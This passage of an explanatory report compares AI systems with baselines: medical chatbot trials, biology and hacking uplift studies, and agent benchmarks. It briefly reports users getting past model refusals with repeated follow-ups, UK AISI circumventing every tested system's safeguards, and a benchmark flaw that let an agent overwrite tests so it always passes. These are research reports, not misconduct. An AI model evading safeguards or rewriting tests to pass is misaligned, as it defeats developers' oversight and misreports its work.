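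### Exams and simulated patients

A trial with over a thousand people is slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts its result. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first used 236 questions about the same medical conditions as the scenarios, taken from a popular benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions matched to a scenario, while fewer than 20 percent of its users got that scenario right.

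The second test replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did. They were also much too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to how hard people found each scenario. A better simulation might be more useful, but researchers would first have to check it against real users.

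### Are the results out of date?

The models in the trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now several generations old, so its results may not hold for newer ones. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a general practitioner who co-authored the trial says that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain, but the article names none of those studies.

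How much the objection matters depends on the question. The old models, working alone, already named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, so more medical knowledge could hardly help. To do better, a newer model would have to get more information from the user or explain its answer better. The old models were right about the level of care only 56 percent of the time, which left much more room to improve. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of 19 studies, found similar results for such decisions, with language models right 58 to 76 percent of the time and lay people 47 to 62 percent.

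Some models from 2026 still give advice too early. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in July on four scripted cases. In one, the patient first blamed food poisoning for their vomiting and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, a combination that can be fatal. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. When given a short instruction to ask about urgent symptoms first, the models did this in none of 12. They did better when the patient stated a dangerous plan, objecting in eight of nine cases even without the instruction.

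*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Google, tested whether a chatbot diagnoses more accurately when it asks questions. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini models. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis. The interviewing versions were on average about 28 percent more accurate than the user-led one. Versions that followed a doctor's standard questions included the right diagnosis among their five suggestions 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for versions that chose their own questions, a difference that chance could explain.

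This is good evidence that a better-designed conversation fixes part of the first problem in the Oxford trial. It does not address the second problem, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list of five conditions, not what users concluded from it. SymptomAI also produced more accurate lists than clinicians who read the same transcripts, but those clinicians could not ask their own questions. The study had no group using a search engine, and it relied on participants to report their doctors' diagnoses.

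Test format complicates the newer results as well. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that a health feature OpenAI launched in January 2026 recommended too little urgency in 51.6 percent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the test made the model choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. They gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, both in that format and as ordinary patient messages, and blame the exam format for the failures. Their criticism of the 51.6 percent figure is fair, but they also used written messages rather than real patients, and neither study measured what a person would do after reading the reply.

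A trial in China comes closer to meeting the objection. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is the registry entry for a completed trial that compared DeepSeek's v3 and r1 models with a search engine in 6,360 adults. Participants answered first without help and then with their assigned tool, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved. The entry contains no results. The exclusion rules may bias the comparison, because the researchers excluded search engine users who finished in under three minutes but DeepSeek users who finished in under six. A participant who took four minutes would therefore be counted only in the search engine group.

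Trained users can gain a lot from a language model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85 percent of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know which findings to report and can judge the model's suggestions, and the model can add more when the disease is rare. But they don't always benefit. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a 2026 pilot trial, found that teams with a language model were neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies, and that they often stopped talking to each other to read its output.

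Newer systems do better in some settings, particularly when they interview the user or when the user has medical training. Nobody appears to have published a trial showing that a 2026 chatbot helps the general public more than a web search does. The Oxford result can't settle this because its participants didn't use 2026 chatbots.

### Copilot against Google

A search engine ought to be good at finding a clinic or a benefit, which is a different task from diagnosing an illness. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich, Ross and Russell randomly assigned 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to use Microsoft Copilot or Google. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the participants completed eight tasks about health services in rural and regional areas.

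| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Name the service that handles aged care applications | 84% | 58% |
| List criteria for a mobility allowance (out of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| Find physiotherapy by video or phone (out of 2) | 1.47 | 1.40 |
| Find nearby aged care providers (out of 2) | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Identify the right travel subsidy | 86% | 80% |
| Find a phone number for help with the allowance | 64% | 79% |
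| Find a mental health centre's name and address | 53% | 69% |
| Find contact details for the subsidy agency | 40% | 50% |

Copilot was clearly better on the first two tasks. The other six showed no clear difference, and Copilot averaged 68.2 percent overall to Google's 65.9 percent. Google was ahead on three tasks, all of which asked for contact details such as a phone number or address. None of those three differences is convincing alone, but the pattern is plausible because an organization's official web page normally gives the correct phone number, while a chatbot can get it wrong.

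The scoring favoured Copilot. Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information and deducted none for errors, so longer answers had more chances to score. The typical answer was 158 characters long in the Copilot group and 65 in the Google group, perhaps because people pasted in Copilot's text. This difference in length could explain some of Copilot's advantage on the allowance criteria, but it is less likely to explain the result on the aged care task, which asked for the name of a single service.

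The choice of product favoured Google. Simmich and colleagues picked Copilot because it was free and needed no account, but the paid AI search tools were substantially more accurate in their preliminary tests. Copilot scored 58.2 percent in those tests, when the researchers pasted in the questions. People using it later scored ten points higher, whereas in the Oxford study people using chatbots scored lower than the chatbots did alone. Copilot's users may have checked its sources or asked again when an answer looked wrong. However, the preliminary figure comes from only three attempts, and Copilot may have improved in the meantime.

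Participants rated Google as easier to learn and were more willing to adopt it. Most were confident internet users who lived in cities, so the study is weak evidence of how well the tools would serve people who struggle with a search engine.

A comparison like this is becoming harder to run, because a control group that uses ordinary web search today will often read an AI's answer first. Google had introduced AI-written summaries in Australia a month before recruitment began. The summaries appeared only to people who were logged in, so the researchers told the Google group to use a private window, but they could not check whether everyone did.

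### Persuasion

AI has done far better against a human baseline in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both are strong baselines, and a campaign that wants to raise money would otherwise hire people like the canvassers. A donation is also an action, so it is better evidence than a change of opinion on a questionnaire.

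The results probably differ from those for medical advice partly because a persuasive chatbot doesn't depend on the user's skill. A patient has to supply the right facts and then choose the right suggestion, while a potential donor only has to read and respond. The extra money also goes to the campaign rather than to the chatbot's users, and the comparison doesn't show whether donors are better off for giving it.

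### Writing software

Users' impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for a control group. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

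In a February 2026 follow-up with newer tools, METR estimated instead that developers from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Leaving those tasks out understates the benefit if they are the ones where AI saves the most time.

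Faster coding does not necessarily produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. A company that measures output by counting code changes could therefore greatly overestimate how much AI increases the software it releases and its customers use.

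## Testing dangerous capabilities against an internet-only control group

Developers and governments test whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks more than a search engine does. Here, unlike with a health chatbot, the hope is that users do no better than people with a search engine. The comparison is needed because much of the relevant knowledge is already in textbooks, research papers and videos, so a model can score highly on a test of dangerous knowledge just by repeating a textbook.

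In its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes uplift to malicious actors as harmful help they could not have got elsewhere, for example from a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers give two groups with internet access a harmless version of the task, or one part of it, and let only one group use AI as well.

These trials matter more now that models do well on exams they used to fail. According to Anthropic, Claude went from doing worse than world-class experts on questions about virology lab problems to comfortably beating them within a year. When models failed such exams, a developer could argue that they were unlikely to help anyone. That argument no longer works for a model that passes, but the model may still be of little use to a beginner in a lab.

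### A moving baseline

The internet now offers many capable chatbots, so an attacker's alternatives improve every few months. Suppose 5 percent of beginners can complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and each of four successive models adds three percentage points. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it will find a small gain every time, even though the success rate rises from 5 to 17 percent over the four models.

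Anthropic avoids this problem in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. (A system card is the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a model.) Blocking all AI for the control group gives a similar baseline.

When deciding whether to release a model, a company can consider whether people can already download an equally capable one, since withholding its own may then achieve little. But if every company compares its model only with its competitors' models, nobody measures the total increase in risk, so a government needs the internet-only baseline.

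### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was the largest public trial of its kind when it appeared in February 2026. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone for four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions.

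The control group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post questions. Firewalls blocked its access to chatbots and AI search summaries. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

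Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI looked more useful on the cell-growing task, which 68.8 percent completed with AI and 55.3 percent without. The p-value for that difference was 0.059 on a one-sided test, which reaches significance more easily than a two-sided one. People with AI also tended to get further. Of the 22 stages of the work that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group.

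So few people finished that the researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with a slight harm or a large benefit.

Most specialists had expected more participants to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12 percent would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, perhaps because experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8 and 16 percent.

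The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it.

### Written questions about biology

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect on work that people can do at a desk. Its 57 novices were given eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries.

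The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between having AI and not having it. But the UK AI Security Institute found an effect of similar size. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

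### How both results can be true

In a written test the answer is the finished product, so a beginner can copy it from the model. Many novices would have scored higher if they had done this. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49 percent, experts 33 percent and novices with AI 25 percent. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots also found that models did better alone than with users.

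To keep cells alive, a beginner has to learn what healthy cells look like and how to avoid contaminating them, and videos teach this well. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The internet was therefore a stronger baseline for laboratory work than for written questions.

The models also made mistakes that beginners could not catch. On the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group did, but they asked for the right ones about as often.

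A gain on one task can also make little difference to how many people complete a long sequence of tasks. If AI really raised success at growing cells from 55.3 to 68.8 percent, and the later tasks went as they did in the control group, the share who completed the core tasks would rise from 6.6 to 8.2 percent, or about one more person in a group of 77.

One of the written sets, which asked novices to design a complex virology procedure, also showed no benefit from AI. They scored 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given everyone the key research paper for this set, so much of the uplift on the other sets may have come from finding the right information. If so, a better-informed control group would have narrowed the gap. This set is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

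UK AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Its report gives no internet-only success rate for those tasks, so the results don't show that the model helped more than the internet alone would have. Progress could also lead to heavier use, because people who get further in an experiment have more to ask about. In the Active Site trial, heavier users of AI were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

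### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned a similar trial on hacking from the research organisation RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people, from novices to participants with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

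Most of the gains in completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. When both groups score close to zero, a trial shows that the task was too hard for these people with these models, but little about whether AI brought them closer to finishing.

On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. If about half the participants were novices, the AI and internet-only groups each had around 40 of them, and the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be about 20 points. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them the basic skills or the motivation to get started.

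Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, though this too was not statistically significant. Comparing only those who finish can understate AI's benefit, because AI may enable some slower people to finish who would otherwise have given up, which lowers the AI group's average speed.

### Experts with and without a model

Trained biologists start much closer to success than beginners, so a little help could matter more. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a complete plan for recreating a known virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Six of the biologists had only the internet, and twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards.

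The twelve wrote significantly better plans than the six, but their plans still averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best plan had two. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Without the control group, the trial would have shown only that every plan was unworkable. The comparison showed that the model still helped, which is a useful warning about later models.

Groups this small give unstable results. Biologists using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those using the even older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6. Opus 4.5 is unlikely to be the better model, and the biologists using it had four days instead of three. Mythos Preview working alone, with extra tools, averaged 4.0 over five runs, so the biologists who used it added little or nothing by this measure.

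Anthropic also asks experts to rate a model's uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2. These ratings are cheaper than a trial but depend on an expert's guess about what a search would have found. One expert warned that a model may seem most helpful on unfamiliar subjects because users can't spot its mistakes there.

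Two months later, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported significant uplift on chemistry tasks compared with a group of non-experts who had only the internet. In a separate exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist to design a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had removed the plant disease specialists' advantage.

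But every team used AI, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists were marginally ahead. The graders estimated that the first exercise would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, instead of 16 hours, but this is a guess, and the software developers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong when they made the same kind of guess.

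### How a trial can miss real uplift

Active Site planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Fewer people succeeded than expected, so the trial could easily miss an important difference. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. For a 90 percent chance, it would have needed more than 400 people in each group.

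The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. One of the trial's researchers wrote for METR that companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. Once the forecasters knew the 2025 result, they expected 7 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. Those are small increases, but the forecasters had just been wrong about 2025, and the better written plans from Anthropic's experts suggest that models have kept improving.

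Participants may not have used the models well. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model find the problem. A determined attacker could spend months learning to get more out of a model, and others may build tools that make models easier to use. But participants who used the models more heavily or uploaded more pictures did no better at growing cells, so practice alone might not have changed the result.

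Refusals matter more in the hacking trial. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-up questions to get past it. The trial is a fair test of what a casual attacker gets from the product, but it understates what the model could do for someone who gets around its safeguards. UK AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. One system took its experts ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 percent of the people with AI showed no sign of trouble with safeguards.

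Other features of these trials make an attack look easier than it is. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The success rates in both groups are therefore higher than real attackers' would be, but the effect on the difference between the groups is less clear.

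### Proving a benefit and proving low risk

A company that claims its AI tool is useful has to show that the gain is greater than zero, while one that claims its model adds little risk has to show that any gain is too small to matter. A single trial can fail to support either claim.

In the laboratory trial, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Because the interval includes values well below 1 and above 2, the result does not show that AI helps beginners in the laboratory, or rule out that it doubles their chances of success. If the trial had no other flaws, the result does support the weaker claim that these models did not triple those chances.

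Unclear evidence should also lead to different decisions. A clinic can keep its current method if a trial fails to show that a diagnostic tool helps, and at worst it misses a useful product. But releasing a model because a trial failed to show that it helps attackers means treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety.

Participants who drop out or ignore the tool usually make it look less useful. Underestimating the tool is the safer error when someone claims a benefit, but the more dangerous one when someone claims low risk. Active Site's main analysis counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of those without, a statistically significant difference. A hospital buying a training tool should rely on the main analysis,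 because some of its staff will also drop out. A regulator worried about a persistent attacker should give more weight to the results for people who attended nearly every session, even though those who stay to the end may differ between the groups.

How much proof to demand depends on the stakes. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecaster put the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. When forecasters were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median rose to 0.7 percent. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, one of the survey's two thresholds for "large", the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion in expected losses. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. Even if the forecasters overestimated the increase a hundredfold, the added expected loss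 would be about 20 times the cost of another such trial.

Zhang and colleagues want governments and developers either to demonstrate that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to add much stronger safeguards. No trial can cover every attacker, task and future tool, so a demand for complete proof could keep useful models off the market indefinitely. Stronger safeguards also block some legitimate research, and Anthropic acknowledged at the June launch that its new safeguards would frustrate some users.

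A developer can also add safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The company "conservatively" treats such models as if they could and adds safeguards accordingly. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it weakens the incentive to measure uplift. The card also says that Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Aguirre and colleagues support proposals to make developers report uplift, which would strengthen the incentive to measure it.

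How long a developer can put off the trial depends on whether it can undo the release. The researcher writing for METR argues that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back, so the trial has to come before the release.

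## Do-nothing, scripted and human baselines in tests of AI agents

An AI agent does a task itself, whereas in the laboratory and hacking trials a model advised people who did the task. In an agent, a language model works towards a goal over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as running a program or clicking through a website, then looks at the result and decides what to do next. Tests usually score the final outcome, such as whether the agent changed a customer's flight or fixed a software bug.

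An AI agent's raw test score is hard to interpret without baselines. A do-nothing baseline shows what an agent would score by taking no action. A cheap alternative, such as a short script or a single call to a language model, shows whether the agent's extra steps are worth paying for. A human baseline shows how skilled people perform on the same work and what they charge.

### Asking the same model again

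By 2024, several teams had built coding agents that planned, debugged or "reflected" on their mistakes. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three of these agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with a much simpler baseline. For the baseline, they asked GPT-4 for a program, ran it on the example tests that came with the problem, and asked again if it failed. They allowed up to five attempts per problem, with slightly more randomness in the later ones.

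| Method (all using GPT-4) | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Up to five calls | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion agent | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB agent | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS agent | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as the repeated calls and solved fewer problems. LDB's 0.1-point lead could easily be due to chance. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new agent with repeated calls on this benchmark, so researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that repeated calls could match.

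A single call solved nine in ten problems, which left little for an agent to add. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and debugging may help on harder problems. Retrying in this way also requires a quick test of whether an answer works, which many tasks lack.

The cheap baseline in this comparison is itself an AI system. The result shows only that the elaborate software around GPT-4 added little on these problems, not that a programmer could do without GPT-4. Most cheap baselines in agent research are also AI systems, so comparisons with them measure the value of added complexity rather than the value of AI.

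Ordinary scripting can also raise a score if the developer knows the tasks in advance. In mid-2024 the agent STeP had the top score, 35.8 percent, on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the kinds of task in the benchmark. To find a Reddit user's profile, for instance, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the site's address. This is a sensible way to automate known tasks, as the developers intended, but it stops working if the site changes its addresses. Scripts like these don't help on unfamiliar websites, so a buyer who wants an agent for such sites should test it on ones its developers have not seen.

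### Benchmarks that pass an agent for doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks. One of them, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Its airline section includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The benchmark checks the final state of the booking database, which a correct refusal leaves unchanged. An agent that stops without reading the request therefore passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, more than the 35 percent passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

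The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful, completing many of the tasks that required a change but wrongly altering bookings in some of the others. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would show whether it did. The problem was much smaller in the retail section, where a do-nothing agent passed 6 percent of tasks.

Agents can also score well on some benchmarks by cheating. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone could overwrite the files without the password. An agent that replaced them with a test that always passes would score 100 percent without doing any of the work. Other flaws make agents look less capable than they are. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered a leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

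In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark developers to report results for a non-AI baseline, such as human experts, and a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. According to their assessment tables, six of the ten benchmarks reported a non-AI baseline, but only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported a trivial agent, and it used a search engine rather than a do-nothing agent. Developers have little reason to leave out a do-nothing agent, since it takes minutes to write and costs almost nothing to run.

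### When the customer would be better off without the agent

Many benchmarks have no scores below zero, so an agent that causes damage scores no lower than one that does nothing. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that separates the two. It is named after forward-deployed engineers, whom software companies send to work inside a customer's organisation. Industry experts turned 20 real projects into 95 simulated tasks, each with a working computer system and staff who answer questions from a fixed script.

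In one task, a vice president at a drilling company asks for a daily summary email and a chat box, neither of which would help much. The company is losing money because an old script attributes some of the drilling downtime to the wrong party, and the vice president has said that the script is outside the project. To succeed, the agent has to discover the error, find the rule in the contract and get approval for the change.

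The benchmark then runs the agent's system on new data and measures the result that matters to the customer, such as hours of downtime correctly charged to a contractor:

uplift = (result with the agent's system − result with the old system) / (result with the experts' system − result with the old system).

The formula has the same form as simple baseline strength. Doing nothing scores 0 and the experts' solution scores 1. Suppose the old system gets 40 hours right, the experts' system 90 and the agent's system 75. The agent's uplift is (75 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 0.70. If its system got only 30 hours right, the uplift would be −0.20. The final score also subtracts a penalty for taking up the staff's time, and an agent that causes a serious incident, such as an unauthorised action, loses any positive uplift.

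| Model | Average score | Average uplift before charges | Tasks below doing nothing (of 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.60 | 18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.37 | 0.57 | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.22 | 0.40 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.21 | 0.38 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.19 | 0.45 | 28 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.07 | 0.27 | 39 |
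| GPT-5.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.12 | 0.00 | 63 |
| Mistral Small 4 | −0.32 | −0.31 | 57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −0.23 | 79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (extended thinking) | −0.35 | −0.27 | 74 |

The charges for asking questions explain part of the last column. GPT-6 Luna's systems left customers no better or worse off on average, but it finished below zero on 63 tasks after these charges were deducted. The experts who wrote the tasks chose the charges, and nobody told the agents about them. For a customer who doesn't mind answering questions, the uplift matters more.

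Even without the charges, the weaker models often delivered a system worse than the old one. Mistral Small 4 did so on 51 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 with extended thinking on 55, compared with one to four tasks for each of the three leading models. A company that picks a weak agent to save money could easily end up worse off than if it had left its system alone.

The top of the scale is harder to interpret because the experts who wrote the reference solutions knew all the hidden facts, whereas an engineer would have to start from the customer's request, as the agents did. Yang and colleagues are still collecting results from human engineers, so the 0.56 doesn't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 is better or worse than a person at this work. The same caution applies to *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which asked agents to build a customer-service system. Its expert-written reference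 scored 82.2 percent, and the best agent scored 23.9 percent according to Yang and colleagues. Such a reference shows that the tasks are possible, but not how well a typical contractor would do them.

FDE-Gym includes a task only if shortcuts, such as passing every uncertain case to a human, score at most 0.8 on it. The best model's average is well below that limit, so a shortcut could still outscore the agents. The shortcuts' actual scores would therefore be a useful baseline.

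### A simple judge

Many tasks have no automatic check, so researchers often use another AI model to judge whether an agent succeeded. More elaborate judges may split the task into smaller goals and check each one separately.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared a minimal judging method with five purpose-built ones on 931 recordings of agents operating phone apps, which people had labelled as successes or failures. The minimal judge receives the instruction, the list of actions and up to 48 small screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. They ran every method with five language models, giving 25 comparisons. The minimal judge was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none.

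Its accuracy ranged from 84.9 to 90.9 percent, depending on the model. Always answering "success" would have been right 52.8 percent of the time. With GPT-5-mini, the minimal judge used about 3,500 tokens per recording, compared with 21,900 for its closest rival. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.)

The researchers did not test all the purpose-built methods in their original form. They left out the first step of one, a check that uses notes written for each task, and another was designed for websites. The results therefore show that the general approach behind these methods adds little, but a method might still do better on the benchmark it was built for. The minimal judge is also AI. The non-AI alternative is a program that checks, for example, whether the phone's alarm is set. This is more reliable, but someone has to write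 a new program for every task.

### The same token budget for an agent and a script

*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three jobs that were too large to do one item at a time. One was to classify 2.6 million pairs of a search query and a product by how relevant the product was. Asking Claude Opus 5 about every pair would have cost about $17,273. The other two were to extract details from product listings and to detect AI-written text. Each agent had 5 million tokens, ten hours and one graphics processor to find a cheaper way, such as writing a program or training a small model.

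The baseline was a fixed script with the same token budget as the agent. It used a cheap model, GLM 5.3 Flash, to label random examples until the tokens ran out, then trained a small language model on those labels with standard settings. The researchers ran the script with two different small models. Across ten agents, three jobs and two attempts at each, the agent did worse than the better small model in 31 of 60 runs and worse than both in 21. Using one small model, chosen in advance for all three jobs, would therefore have beaten the agent in between 21 and 31 runs.

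The same number of tokens costs more with some models than with others. On the search job, the agent running Claude Opus 5 cost $26.28 and scored 0.499, while the one running GLM 5.3 Flash cost $0.83 and scored 0.472. The script also used GLM 5.3 Flash, so a comparison at equal dollar cost would probably have favoured the script even more against the expensive agents. However, the people who wrote the script already knew that training a small model was a good plan, while the agents had to work that out.

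Some agents also managed their token budgets badly, and eight runs used up their tokens without producing the required file. When Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the runs that had hit the limit and let them continue, Claude Opus 5's average AUC for detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929.

A good agent can still save a lot of money. Claude Opus 5's solution to the search job achieved 82 percent of the score that reading every pair would have, at about 1/657 of the cost. Random answers score about 0.20 on this job, so the solution achieved about 73 percent of the gain over guessing that reading every pair would have. The small models in the baseline learned from an AI model's labels, so this comparison too is between two uses of AI.

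### Paid freelance work

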